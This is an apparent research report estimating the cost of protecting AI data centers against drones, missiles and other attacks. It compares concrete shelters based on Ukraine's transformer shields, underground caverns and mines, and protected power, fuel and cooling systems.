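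A rough count of materials supports the size of these figures. A 115-megawatt AI building measuring 500 by 1,000 feet and 30 feet high would need about 22,000 cubic meters of concrete for walls 1.4 meters thick and an inner roof 22.5 centimeters thick. At $1,500 per cubic meter, the concrete would cost $33 million, or $0.3 million per megawatt. Heavier columns and foundations could plausibly account for much of the difference from the manual's $0.7 million. The columns would also get in the way, because the manual's concrete roofs span at most 6 meters and rows of racks need open floor.

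All this applies to new buildings. The Department considers it impractical in most cases to strengthen existing ones against mortars and rockets, partly because the roof has to come off, and in an occupied data hall the servers would have to be moved out first.

The 2008 manual also excludes attacks by aircraft, including remote-controlled ones, as too unlikely to plan for. The Shahed drones that Russia and Iran use carry at least about 50 kilograms of explosive, far more than a mortar bomb, and can hit the building directly. The table therefore prices protection against small drones and near misses, but not against a direct hit by a Shahed.

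### The Guam command center

The Missile Defense Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction Project Summary by Location* (2025) seems to give a price for a much stronger building, a command center on Guam for the island's missile defenses. The 57,000-square-foot building costs $286 million, or $5,018 per square foot. Its 7.3-megawatt power plant costs another $34 million, or $4,689 per kilowatt. With switchgear, fuel tanks, site work, contingency, supervision and design, the project comes to $471 million.

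The conversion to an AI building takes three steps:

1. At Abilene's density, a megawatt of IT power needs 500,000 ÷ 115 ≈ 4,350 square feet of floor.
2. At the Guam price, that floor costs 4,350 × $5,018 ≈ $21.8 million.
3. The budget form gives Guam a construction cost index of 2.75, relative to a standard American location at 1. At mainland prices the floor costs 21.8 ÷ 2.75 ≈ $7.9 million.

Neither result is the added cost of hardening, because the comparable parts of an ordinary AI data center (land and buildings, cooling, and other electrical and mechanical equipment, but not power equipment) already cost about $9 million per megawatt. Dividing by 2.75 probably overcorrects, since a chiller costs nearly the same in any location. But most of the high price per square foot clearly comes from the location and the machinery inside.

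In the same project's budget, a small entry control building costs $806 per square foot and the switchgear building costs $7,705 per square foot, more than the command center. The price excludes another $51 million from other budgets for items such as furniture and equipment to support radars and launchers.

The form is also vague about protection. It requires the building to stand on base isolators, bearings that let the ground move beneath it in an earthquake, and the power plant to keep working with two units out of service. It has no blast load, wall thickness or electromagnetic requirement, only a general requirement to follow the military building code, which includes antiterrorism rules. Under the 2008 manual, planners should list the cost of such protection on a separate line of this type of form, but the command center's form has no such line. The $5,018 may include the cost of blast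 protection, or the building may have very little blast protection.

The power plant is no clearer a guide. At mainland prices it would cost about $1,700 per kilowatt, less than the $2,500 per kilowatt that Lee and Greenbaum assume for new commercial capacity.

### Ukraine's concrete shelters

Ukraine has better evidence, because its enemy has tested the structures. After Russia began its mass attacks on the power grid in 2022, the government defined three levels of protection for substations. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), from the Ukrainian news site Censor.net, describes them:

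- **Level I** consists of sandbags and gabions (wire baskets filled with sand or stone) against fragments.
- **Level II** is a reinforced concrete structure around a large transformer that can withstand hits by attack drones.
- **Level III** is a much larger structure meant to survive direct hits by individual missiles.

Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, at first paid 69 million hryvnias ($1.6 million, at about 42 hryvnias to the dollar) for a Level II shelter and later up to 120 million ($2.9 million) on average. A state restoration agency paid 200 million to 500 million ($5 million to $12 million) for the same level. A parliamentary inquiry judged Ukrenergo's prices to be in line with the market and the agency's three to four times too high. Outsiders can hardly check this because the designs and material prices are secret, according to Komersant's *Ukraine has classified the prices for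 the protection of energy facilities*.

Ukrenergo's total spending implies a similar cost per shelter. By the end of 2025 the company had spent about $300 million on concrete shields for more than half its transformers, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*. Its former head put the number of large transformers at 160 to 180 in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters* (2025). Each shelter therefore cost at most about $3.8 million on average.

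The shelters have worked well against drones. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that some had withstood up to 20 hits by Shaheds, according to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*. Shmyhal had an interest in praising the program, but the parliamentary inquiry, which criticized the spending, also found only one case in which a missile pierced a finished Level II shelter and destroyed the transformer. Russia destroyed several more transformers whose shelters were unfinished.

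The restoration agency signed 22 contracts for each of the two higher levels, worth 19.3 billion hryvnias for Level II and about five times as much, 98.3 billion, for Level III. Foreign partners saw no point in paying for so many untested Level III structures, and work on them stopped with the sites between 10 and 56 percent complete. Shmyhal called Level III "still an experiment," according to UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun*.

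### From a transformer to an AI building

The price of a shelter depends mainly on the area of its walls and roof. The dimensions are secret, so this estimate assumes a box 20 meters wide, 25 meters long and 15 meters high, with 1,850 square meters of wall and roof. At $2.9 million, the shelter costs about $1,550 per square meter. The AI building has 54,800 square meters of wall and roof, or 477 per megawatt. At that rate, protecting it would cost $0.74 million per megawatt. The computer halls alone have 63 square meters per megawatt, which would cost $0.1 million.

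American labor costs far more than Ukrainian labor, so the table doubles these prices. The doubling and the size of the box are both assumptions. If the real shelters have half the assumed surface, every figure for Levels II and III doubles again. The Level III figures are five times the Level II figures, which is the ratio between the restoration agency's contracts.

| Protection | Million dollars per megawatt of IT power | Share of construction cost without chips | Share of chip spending |
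|---|---|---|---|
| Mortars and rockets, whole building | 0.4–0.7 | 3–6% | 1–3% |
| Level II, whole building | 1.5 | 12% | 6% |
| Level II, computer halls only | 0.2 | 2% | 1% |
| Level III, whole building | 7.5 | 60% | 30% |
| Level III, computer halls only | 1.0 | 8% | 4% |

The Level III figures are the least certain because they rest on contracts that nobody has completed. In a separate estimate, the head of the restoration agency said that enclosing a large thermal power plant would take about five years and probably cost tens of billions of hryvnias. Twenty billion hryvnias is about $480 million. Enclosing an AI building for that amount would cost about $4 million per megawatt at Ukrainian prices, close to the $3.7 million that the table's method gives before doubling.

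For operators worried about drones, Level II protection around the halls is cheap, at about 1 percent of the value of the chips. Extending it to the whole building costs seven times as much, because most of the floor area is outside the halls, in spaces such as electrical rooms and corridors.

A Level II building would still be a poor defense against a state with accurate missiles. One Russian missile has pierced a shelter, and a ballistic missile or penetrating bomb hits with more energy than a drone. A nearby nuclear explosion would push on the walls for up to about a second, too long for their mass to help much. An electromagnetic pulse would pass through the concrete. The cooling units and transformers outside would remain exposed to drones. Ukrenergo faced a similar problem at its substations and now builds "Level II-plus" protection, which covers the main control nodes as well as the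 transformers.

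## Building in rock, in old mines or under earth cover

After Ukrainian drones struck data centers in October 2026, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development recommended that owners put particularly important sites underground or in bunkers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). Enough earth or rock can stop accurate missiles that would break through a concrete shell on the surface.

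By the estimates below, moving only the computer halls into a new rock cavern would add roughly $0.3 million per megawatt of IT power, or about 1 percent of chip spending. Moving a whole AI building would add about $4.5 million per megawatt, or 17 percent. Using an old mine can cost much less, but few mines are large enough, dry enough and close enough to a strong power grid.

### Three ways to go underground

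In cut-and-cover construction, builders cast a concrete box in an open pit, which they keep dry with pumps. They wrap the box in a waterproof membrane and lay drains around its base before they put the earth back. Under 3 meters of soil, the roof must carry more than 5 tonnes per square meter. Designers can bury a separate concrete slab above the roof so that a warhead explodes before it reaches the building. The structure can withstand fragments, drones and near misses. A thick one can also withstand some direct missile hits, but a heavy penetrating bomb can still go through it.

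An old mine or bunker needs little or no digging. Workers pry loose rock from the roof, fasten the rest with steel bolts and spray it with concrete. Then they level the floor, dig drains and install fans. The new owner has to accept the existing layout. In many limestone mines, the racks must fit between rows of thick rock pillars that hold up the roof. The protection depends on how much rock lies above. The Pionen data center, in a civil defense bunker from 1943, is about 100 feet (30 meters) below Stockholm (Miller, 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*).

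To build a new cavern, miners first drive a tunnel into a hillside or sink a shaft. They then drill and blast the rock, clear the fumes with fans and haul the rubble away. They usually open the top of the cavern first, so they can secure the roof with bolts and sprayed concrete before they dig down to the floor. A data center also needs permanent drains and pumps, shafts for fresh air, and an inner lining or canopy to keep dripping water off the servers.

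Tens of meters of hard rock will stop any conventional missile and most penetrating bombs. When American bombers attacked Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in June 2025, they aimed at its ventilation shafts because the plant lay under some 80 to 90 meters of rock. Depth also gives limited protection against nuclear weapons. Survival Condo, a Kansas company, offers bunkers 200 feet underground with concrete walls 9 feet thick. The physicist Jonas Mureika told the news site Semafor that a nuclear strike within about 1,000 feet would damage such a bunker.

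### The cost of earth cover

A count of materials gives a rough price for cut-and-cover construction. The example is the 115-megawatt building used for the blast estimates, which measures 500 by 1,000 feet and is 30 feet high. The assumptions are:

- a roof and walls 1 meter thick and a floor 0.6 meters thick, at $1,500 per cubic meter of reinforced concrete
- about 640,000 cubic meters of earth to dig, store and partly put back, at $30 per cubic meter
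- waterproofing for the roof and walls, at $150 per square meter

The concrete costs $124 million, the earthwork $19 million and the waterproofing $8 million. The total is $151 million, or $1.3 million per megawatt. The same method gives a little under $0.2 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt computer hall of 200 by 250 feet.

These figures are probably too low because, like the concrete estimate for the blast-resistant building, they leave out heavier columns and foundations. Doubling them, as the gap in that case suggests, gives $2.6 million for the whole building and $0.3 million for the halls. But the concrete box replaces an ordinary shell, which saves perhaps $1 million per megawatt for the whole building. So earth cover costs about as much as the drone-proof concrete shell on the surface and protects better. The main drawback is that the owner cannot easily extend or rearrange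 the building later.

### How much space a megawatt needs

The cost of a new cavern follows from a simple formula:

cavern cost per megawatt = volume per megawatt × cost per cubic meter + access tunnels + lining and services

The same 115-megawatt building, which is based on those in Abilene, gives an upper figure for the volume:

500 × 1,000 × 30 ÷ 115 ≈ 130,000 cubic feet ≈ 3,700 cubic meters per megawatt

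The computer halls alone need far less space. At 500 square feet per megawatt and a height of 20 feet, they take up 10,000 cubic feet (about 283 cubic meters) per megawatt.

A designer paying for every cubic meter would probably choose something in between. Offices, loading docks and storage can stay on the surface, but the electrical rooms, batteries and pumps would need to go underground with the halls, which depend on them, because an attacker could otherwise destroy them. The estimates below assume 1,000 cubic meters per megawatt for the halls and this equipment together. The figure was not measured in a real building, and it excludes generators and the equipment that releases heat into the air, which are harder to put underground.

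### What a cubic meter costs

Two large projects give useful prices. Each price is the contract sum divided by the usable volume of the caverns, so it includes the cost of the access tunnels.

The Jurong Rock Caverns in Singapore store oil 130 meters underground. The project cost about 950 million Singapore dollars, according to Amberg Engineering's *Jurong Rock Cavern*. Miners dug out some 3 million cubic meters of rock to create 1.47 million cubic meters of storage. The rest of the space went to tunnels and to galleries that keep the surrounding rock full of water, which stops the oil from leaking out. The construction contract of 890 million Singapore dollars was worth $594 million at the time, according to TankTerminals' *Singapore underground storage launch delayed to 2013*. At that exchange rate, the project cost $430 per cubic meter of storage. American construction costs have risen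 by roughly 65 percent since the contract was signed in 2009, so that is about $700 per cubic meter in 2026 dollars.

This figure is low for an American site because labor is cheaper in Singapore and servers, unlike oil, can't sit against bare rock. The final cost is also in dispute. Kukolja's *Singapore opens underground oil storage facility* gives it as $1.7 billion without specifying the currency. If that means Singapore dollars, the price rises to nearly $1,300 per cubic meter.

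The second project is the Long-Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF), a physics laboratory nearly a mile down in a former gold mine in South Dakota. The U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative HEP* lists three caverns totaling 250,800 cubic yards, or about 192,000 cubic meters. The two largest are each 20 meters wide, 28 meters high and 150 meters long (Fermilab, *Largest neutrino experiment in the US wins Project of the Year Award*). The excavation contract was worth $204 million (Neidballa 2023, *Fermi Long Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF)*). Fermilab said when it awarded the contract that the work also included the connecting tunnels and several smaller rooms. The contract works out at $1,060 per cubic meter of cavern in prices of about 2021, or about $1,250 in 2026 dollars if costs have risen by 17 percent since then.

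Before the main excavation could begin, contractors had to repair the mine's shaft and build a crusher and conveyors to bring the rock to the surface. Neidballa puts the cost of this preparation and of construction management at $205 million, which doubles the price to about $2,500 per cubic meter. A data center in a hillside would not need most of this work, because trucks could drive straight in, but one built very deep or under flat land might.

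The table adds an assumed 20 percent to each price for lining, drainage and ventilation. LBNF's separate $150 million contract for buildings and infrastructure is not a good guide to this cost, because it seems to cover mostly power distribution and chilled water, which a surface data center also needs.

| Case | Basis and approximate base year | 2026 dollars per usable cubic meter | With lining and services |
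|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Jurong, 2009 | $700 | $840 |
| Middle | LBNF excavation contract, 2021 | $1,250 | $1,500 |
| High | LBNF excavation, preparation and management, 2021 | $2,500 | $3,000 |

### Low, middle and high cases

Multiplying these prices by the volumes gives the cost of the cavern. The owner no longer needs an ordinary shell for the parts of the data center that go underground, but still has to pay for floors, inner walls, roads and drainage. The table assumes this saves half of the $2 million per megawatt for shell and sitework, scaled by the share of floor area moved underground.

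| What goes underground | Cubic meters per megawatt | Low | Middle | High | Saved on the surface | Premium in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer halls | 283 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Halls, electrical rooms and pumps | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Whole building | 3,700 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

*All costs are in million 2026 dollars per megawatt of IT power.*

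In the middle case, the premium for a gigawatt is about $0.3 billion for the halls alone, $1.1 billion with electrical rooms and pumps, and $4.5 billion for the whole building. These premiums are 3, 9 and 38 percent of the construction cost without chips, and 1, 4 and 17 percent of chip spending.

The cost depends more on what is moved underground than on the price of digging. The high price per cubic meter is less than four times the low one, but the whole building takes up 13 times as much space as the halls. Digging space for the halls is a small part of the total cost because each cubic meter holds about $92,000 worth of chips and, in the middle case, costs $1,500 to excavate and line.

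A Russian estimate for buried data centers is close to the figure for the whole building. Denis Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting expects them to cost 30 to 40 percent more than surface sites of the same power and reliability, according to Karasev's article on the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026). That is $3.6 million to $4.8 million more per megawatt at the $12 million baseline. Patrikeev attributes the extra cost to mining work, waterproofing and underground ventilation. The figures may be close partly by coincidence, since Russian prices differ and he probably had less densely packed servers in mind.

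An old mine in good condition would save most of the excavation cost. If the owner only had to pay for lining and services, the halls, electrical rooms and pumps would cost about $0.25 million per megawatt in the middle case. That is less than the $0.4 million saved by not building a surface shell, so the mine could in principle be cheaper than a new building. But the owner would also have to buy or lease the mine, strengthen weak parts of its roof and bring in power and cooling, and these costs vary too much between mines for a general estimate.

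All these figures could also be too low, because large underground projects often exceed their budgets. At the Jurong groundbreaking, Singapore's trade minister announced a budget of 700 million Singapore dollars (*Minister Lim Hng Kiang at the Ground-breaking Ceremony*). The later estimate of 950 million was 36 percent higher. In May 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy reported that buildings and civil works at the other end of the neutrino project, near Chicago, would cost twice as much as planned, though those works include much more than excavation.

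### Denser racks, poor rock and wide halls

Denser racks make a cavern cheaper per megawatt because its cost depends on its volume. A conventional server rack draws perhaps 10 kilowatts and needs about 30 square feet, including its share of the aisles. A megawatt of these racks therefore needs 3,000 square feet of floor, which comes to 1,700 cubic meters at a height of 20 feet, and a cavern that size costs $2.5 million in the middle case. Vera Rubin racks draw about 240 kilowatts each, and a cavern for a megawatt of them costs $0.4 million, even with a generous allowance for cooling equipment.

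This trend could continue with later generations of chips, so a cavern built today could hold more computing power in ten years. But the owner would need to bring in more electricity and remove more heat. LBNF's caverns, for example, have enough volume for almost 700 megawatts of computer halls if builders divided them into several floors, but the project's specifications call for only 10 megawatts of power underground and 7 megawatts of heat removal.

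The price per cubic meter depends heavily on the rock. In hard rock with few cracks, like much of the bedrock in Norway, Sweden and Finland, a cavern needs little more than bolts and a thin layer of sprayed concrete. This is one reason these countries have so many civil defense shelters in rock. In weak or broken rock, miners have to blast in shorter steps and install support after each one. They may also need steel arches or a thick concrete lining. The rock at Jurong was severely folded and faulted, according to Amberg Engineering, so the price can be low even in imperfect rock. An owner has to drill into the rock to learn what it is like, and even then may find a weak zone only during excavation.

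Groundwater raises costs during construction and afterward. Miners inject cement into the cracks ahead of the tunnel to reduce the flow, and workers have to catch and pump out whatever still gets in. In a data center, the pumps need backup power, because a long power failure could flood the halls. Jurong's builders pumped water into the rock instead of keeping it out, so the project's cost is little help in estimating the cost of keeping a cavern dry.

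Cavern width is also limited, because a wider roof puts more loose rock above the hall and needs longer bolts set closer together. The 100-megawatt hall used in these estimates is 200 feet (61 meters) wide. That is as wide as the mountain cavern that holds the Olympic ice rink at Gjøvik, Norway, one of the widest ever built for public use. Most sites would need narrower caverns side by side. At LBNF's width of 20 meters, the hall would become three caverns, each about 76 meters long.

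Separate caverns make the network harder to build. Miners have to leave thick walls of rock between the caverns to carry the load, and if each wall is as wide as a cavern, the three caverns span 100 meters. Copper cables between racks work over about 3 meters and cheaper optical cables over about 50 meters, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Some links would therefore need more expensive long-distance optics. The designer could instead stack several floors of racks in a tall cavern. That keeps the cables short, but the floors have to carry heavy racks full of liquid, and crews need lifts to replace the racks.

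Servers are still much easier to reach for repairs underground than underwater. Teague and colleagues note that large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. In a cavern, technicians can walk to a failed server, and the owner can replace whole generations of chips as long as the tunnels are wide enough for the racks.

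### Was digging ever the main expense?

In large projects with expensive equipment, excavation has usually been a minor part of the cost. The U.S. Department of Energy expects the neutrino project to cost $3.28 billion. The excavation contract is 6 percent of that, or about 12 percent with preparation and management. The total includes a particle beam and a second set of buildings near Chicago, so excavation is a larger share of the cost of the South Dakota site alone.

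The Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado gives a Cold War comparison. The US Air Force built this command center inside a granite mountain to survive a nuclear attack, and it began full operation in 1967. Commonly cited figures put the total cost at $142 million and the rock removed at 693,000 tons, which is about 237,000 cubic meters. They do not show how much of the money went into digging, but recent prices allow a rough reconstruction:

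1. American construction costs are about 14 times what they were in the mid-1960s, so the complex would cost about $2 billion today.
2. LBNF's miners removed some 800,000 tons of rock, or about 260,000 cubic meters. The excavation contract therefore came to roughly $920 per cubic meter of rock in 2026 dollars.
3. At that price, the digging at Cheyenne Mountain would cost $220 million, or about 11 percent of the total. With preparation and management as expensive as at LBNF, it would be about 22 percent.

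This comparison is rough, because miners in the 1960s had different machines, wages and safety rules, and Cheyenne Mountain was easier to reach than the bottom of a deep mine. Still, digging would have had to cost several times the LBNF price to account for most of the total. The rest of the money went to the steel buildings inside the mountain, which stand on springs to absorb shock, and to power, air filtration, communications and computers.

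The cavern would be an even smaller share of the cost of an AI data center, because the equipment costs so much more. In the middle case, with the halls, electrical rooms and pumps underground, the cavern would account for about 4 percent of the site's total cost, including chips.

### What the Raven Rock budget pays for

The US military's 2026 budget request seems to price construction inside a mountain at $1,233 per square foot. That is the rate for a 7,917-square-foot addition at the Raven Rock Mountain Complex, a Cold War command center in Pennsylvania that serves as a backup to the Pentagon. The addition is part of a $34 million request for an operations facility there, according to Washington Headquarters Services' *Military Construction Defense-Wide Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025).

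The money is almost certainly not for work inside the rock. The building will have offices, a kitchen, a gym, lockers, sleeping quarters and storage. Site preparation involves clearing vegetation, moving earth, grading and removing boulders, and the project includes roads, parking, landscaping and stormwater basins. There is no mention of tunneling, rock support or blast protection. The facility replaces small modular buildings that staff cannot reach by a protected route, which also suggests it will be on the surface.

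Multiplying the Raven Rock price of $1,233 per square foot by the 4,350 square feet of floor that Abilene has per megawatt gives $5.4 million per megawatt, almost exactly the middle cost of a cavern for a whole building. The match is a coincidence, because the Raven Rock price is for a small, secure office building at a military site, including a kitchen and plumbing, and can't be used to estimate the cost of excavation.

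### How close existing sites come to a gigawatt

Most commercial underground data centers are small, and nearly all occupy space that someone else dug for another purpose. Miller describes several, including Pionen, a bunker run by the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof, and a second bunker that Bahnhof is converting in Gothenburg. The best known in North America belongs to Iron Mountain, a records storage company, and occupies a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania.

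Iron Mountain rents out 330,000 square feet of data center space there, according to Semafor. With AI servers at Abilene's density, the space would hold about 76 megawatts of IT power. It could hold 660 megawatts if it contained only computer halls at 500 square feet per megawatt. Space is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, but neither figure describes the mine's present power supply, which serves ordinary business customers.

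The largest commercial example is probably the Lefdal Mine Datacenter, a former olivine mine in Norway. Its operator has advertised room for about 200 megawatts when the site is fully developed, though it has not used that much so far. The mine has wide, tall chambers and a deep fjord next door for cooling water, advantages that few mines share.

New bunkers built for data centers are even rarer. According to Karasev, Oracle announced a site 50 meters underground in Israel in 2021. Survival Condo told Semafor that it had quoted a cryptocurrency company $64 million for a data center with executive suites. Its lowest quote was $45 million, for 11 floors of living quarters and 4 floors of computers. None of the bunker builders that Semafor interviewed could point to a completed project of this kind. The quotes also do not separate the cost of the data center from the cost of the living quarters,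 so they cannot be used to estimate the cost per gigawatt.

In November 2026 the newspaper Vedomosti reported that Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, planned to build underground data centers and was discussing one with the mining company Norilsk Nickel (Nornickel). Vedomosti's sources expected the sites to withstand drones and some missiles, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Norilsk Nickel would bring experience in underground construction and mine safety. Karasev also cites its mining equipment and infrastructure in cold regions as a reason for its involvement.

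Rostelecom treats building underground as the last of three levels of protection. The first is a backup site with copies of the data, and the second is spreading computing over several distant locations. These first two levels are cheaper and may be enough for government records and business services. An AI company can copy a model's weights to another site at little cost, but it would still have to replace any chips destroyed in an attack.

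The reports on Rostelecom's talks give no size, cost or opening date for the site, but their emphasis on backup for government and corporate clients suggests it would be far smaller than an AI campus. At 1,000 cubic meters per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus would need a million cubic meters of caverns, five times the volume of LBNF's and about two-thirds of Jurong's oil storage. Miners have already dug caverns this large, but no one has yet filled them with computers.

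## Protecting the power supply and the cooling

A cavern full of servers stops working within minutes if it loses power or cannot get rid of its heat. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the closed cooling loop at its Fairwater AI site near Atlanta holds about as much water as 20 homes use in a year. At 300 gallons per home per day, that is roughly 8,300 cubic meters. A gigawatt of servers would warm this much water by 10 degrees Celsius in under six minutes.

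The extra cost therefore depends mostly on how much of the data center the owner protects. By the estimates below, protecting only the servers costs $0.2 million to $0.3 million per megawatt of IT power. Adding the transformers, pumps and an hour of batteries raises this to between $1.1 million and $1.7 million. Protecting everything, including generators for the full load, costs $5.7 million to $12.1 million per megawatt, or 22 to 47 percent of chip spending.

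### Three protected boundaries

- **Servers only:** The owner encloses the computer halls in drone-proof concrete or puts them in a cavern. An attack on the outdoor equipment leaves the chips intact but idle until crews repair the site.
- **Servers and short-term support:** The boundary also takes in the transformers, switchgear, pumps and batteries. The site still depends on the grid and on outdoor coolers, but it can save its work, shut down in good order and restart once both are available.
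- **Everything:** The owner adds generators for the full load, a stock of fuel and a way to handle the heat. Only this boundary lets the site keep computing through a long grid failure, such as one caused by a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

In all three cases, an owner who fears such a pulse also needs filters wherever a power line enters the shield.

### Transformers, pumps and batteries

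Ukraine's transformer shelters can be used to roughly estimate a protection factor, the cost of a shelter divided by the cost of the equipment inside it. A drone-proof shelter costs about $2.9 million. A 150-tonne transformer of the kind Ukrenergo installs costs $4.3 million, according to Shevchuk's *Ukraine has received a 150-tonne transformer worth $4.3 million from international partners*. Doubling the shelter's price to account for American labor, as in the estimate for concrete shells, brings it to $5.8 million, for a protection factor of about 1.35.

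This factor could be far too low. The price of one shelter near Kyiv rose from 88 million to 420 million hryvnias (about $10 million), according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Price of concrete shelter for Kyiv power site surges to $10M* (2026). A lawmaker is questioning the increase. The factor works best for equipment that resembles a transformer, because the cost of a shelter depends on the size of its contents rather than their value.

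Even so, transformers are a cheap part of the site to protect. If we assume each one handles 200 megavolt-amperes, a site that draws 1.3 gigawatts needs seven, plus one in reserve. Eight shelters at $5.8 million each cost $46 million, or about $50,000 per megawatt of IT power.

Contracts for Ukraine's nuclear plants provide a check on this figure. The state company Energoatom signed contracts worth 6.9 billion hryvnias ($164 million) for protective structures at three plants, according to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system*. The plants have a combined capacity of about 7.8 gigawatts, so the contracts cost $0.02 million per megawatt, or $0.04 million after doubling. The comparison is loose because the type of protection is secret, and investigators' recordings suggest that officials discussed kickbacks of 10 to 15 percent on such contracts.

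A complete second set of eight transformers would cost $34 million, less than the shelters. Spares also help if a missile breaks through the concrete, provided the owner stores them elsewhere. Ukrenergo pays for both. It raised €725 million and set aside about €312 million of that for protective structures and another part for reserve equipment.

Burying whole substations costs more. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* (2026), Ukrenergo had put one substation in an underground concrete bunker by February 2026 and was working on another, at tens of millions of dollars each. If an AI site needed four and each cost $50 million, they would add $0.2 million per megawatt.

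The electrical rooms and pumps take up more space than the big transformers. Together with the computer halls, they need about 1,000 cubic meters per megawatt, the same figure assumed in the cavern estimates. A 100-megawatt building 20 feet high would then have about 19,500 square meters of walls and roof. Drone-proof concrete for it would cost $0.6 million per megawatt at the doubled Ukrainian rate, while a cavern would cost $1.1 million per megawatt more than an ordinary surface building.

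Batteries that can carry the full load for an hour must hold 1.3 megawatt-hours per megawatt of IT power, which costs $0.4 million at an assumed $300 per kilowatt-hour. An owner who only wants time to save a training run could install a few minutes of storage and spend much less.

### The generators that many AI sites leave out

Conventional data centers usually have enough diesel generators to keep running through a power failure. One of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon builds for the AI company Anthropic, has plans for 238, according to Epoch AI. But many newer AI sites don't have full backup power. Microsoft chose a location near Atlanta with a reliable grid so that it could omit on-site generation and battery backup for its AI chips. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026) found that specialist AI cloud companies often reserve backup power for storage,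 networking and control systems. These companies can resume work from saved checkpoints, so they lose little in a short outage.

A hardened site that must survive without the grid can't make this saving. Its owner has to buy a power plant that a surface competitor doesn't need, so the plant's full price belongs in the premium. Epoch AI's $12 million construction baseline may include some conventional backup, which would reduce the extra cost relative to that baseline but not relative to a stripped-down competitor.

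A competing surface data center may also have its own power plant. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that companies had placed firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generation for AI by September 2026. If both sites generate all their own power, only the cost of protecting the plant counts toward the hardening premium.

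Prices for such plants vary with the equipment and with how much spare capacity the owner wants. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, give these installed costs per kilowatt:

| Type of generation | Dollars per kilowatt, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Industrial gas turbines | 1,500–1,800 |
| Turbines derived from jet engines | 1,700–2,000 |
| Gas engines | 1,700–2,000 |
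| Fuel cells | 3,000–4,000 |

A plant needs some extra capacity so that the site can keep running when a generator fails or is under repair. Pandey and colleagues put this at 10 to 17 percent for a large off-grid site in Texas. With 15 percent extra, a site needs about 1.5 megawatts of generation per megawatt of IT power:

1.3 × 1.15 ≈ 1.5

At $1,850 per kilowatt, the middle of the range for gas engines, this costs $2.8 million. The Guam command center's power plant, at about $1,700 per kilowatt in mainland prices, is at the bottom of the same range.

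Holbrook and colleagues put the cost much higher, at about $5 billion for an off-grid site with a gigawatt of IT power, or $5 million per megawatt. Part of the gap may reflect a more generous design, but prices have also risen. The research firm Wood Mackenzie expects gas turbines alone to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 level, according to *Gas turbine costs to spike 195% from data center boom, report says* (Marshall, 2026). That is only about a third of the installed cost of an industrial turbine today. Nearly every other major component, including transformers, has also become more expensive, according to GridLab's *Gas Turbine Costs Report* (2025).

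### Putting a power plant behind concrete

Multiplying the plant price of $2.8 million per megawatt by the protection factor of 1.35 gives $3.8 million per megawatt for drone-proof shelters. The calculation uses the lower plant price because a rise in turbine prices doesn't make the shelters larger.

Estimating from floor area gives a lower figure. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a design for a 500-megawatt site whose gas generators occupy 0.04 square miles, or about 207 square meters per megawatt. At that density, 1.3 megawatts of supply would take up 270 square meters. A drone-proof roof over this area would cost about $0.8 million at the doubled Ukrainian rate. If walls add half as much, the total is $1.3 million. The solar panels in the same design cover 19.7 square miles, so of the two, an owner could realistically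 enclose only the gas generators.

Shelters that stop missiles might cost five times as much, or $6 million to $19 million per megawatt. A cavern would probably be cheaper, at about $4.9 million per megawatt. This assumes that the generators occupy the same 270 square meters and need 12 meters of height, or about 3,200 cubic meters, at the middle price of $1,500 per cubic meter with lining and services. The power plant would take up about three times as much space as the computer halls, electrical rooms and pumps combined.

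It would also need very large openings. A gas turbine takes in roughly 2.5 kilograms of air per second for each megawatt it produces. For 1.3 gigawatts, that is about 2,700 cubic meters of air per second. If the air moves at 15 meters per second, the intake shafts need a total cross-section of 180 square meters. The hot exhaust takes up even more room. An attacker who can't reach the turbines could try to block these shafts.

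Fuel is easier to protect. Generators that are 40 percent efficient would burn about 7,800 cubic meters of diesel a day to supply the site. An oil cavern that holds ten days' worth would cost $55 million at Singapore's $700 per cubic meter, and filling it would cost another $78 million at an assumed $1 per liter. The total is $0.13 million per megawatt. An attacker can cut a gas pipeline far from the site, so the owner would need generators that can burn liquid fuel, which many gas engines can't.

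Ukrainian power companies have mostly decided against enclosing whole plants. The head of the state restoration agency called enclosing a large thermal plant "absolutely unrealistic" and recommended protecting individual parts so that the plant can keep running at reduced output. DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, concentrates on fast repairs instead. Both have to protect old plants that were not designed for war. A new AI site could place its generators in several separate blocks, but it would still need all of them to run at full load.

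### Storing a day's heat

An owner cannot enclose the outdoor coolers in concrete, because they work by moving large amounts of outside air. To keep the servers running after an attack on the coolers, the owner can let the servers' heat build up in a protected body of water.

One gigawatt for one day is 8.64 × 10¹³ joules. Warming a cubic meter of water by 1 degree Celsius takes about 4.18 million joules, so the volume needed for a rise of 20 degrees is:

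8.64 × 10¹³ ÷ (4.18 × 10⁶ × 20) ≈ 1.03 million cubic meters

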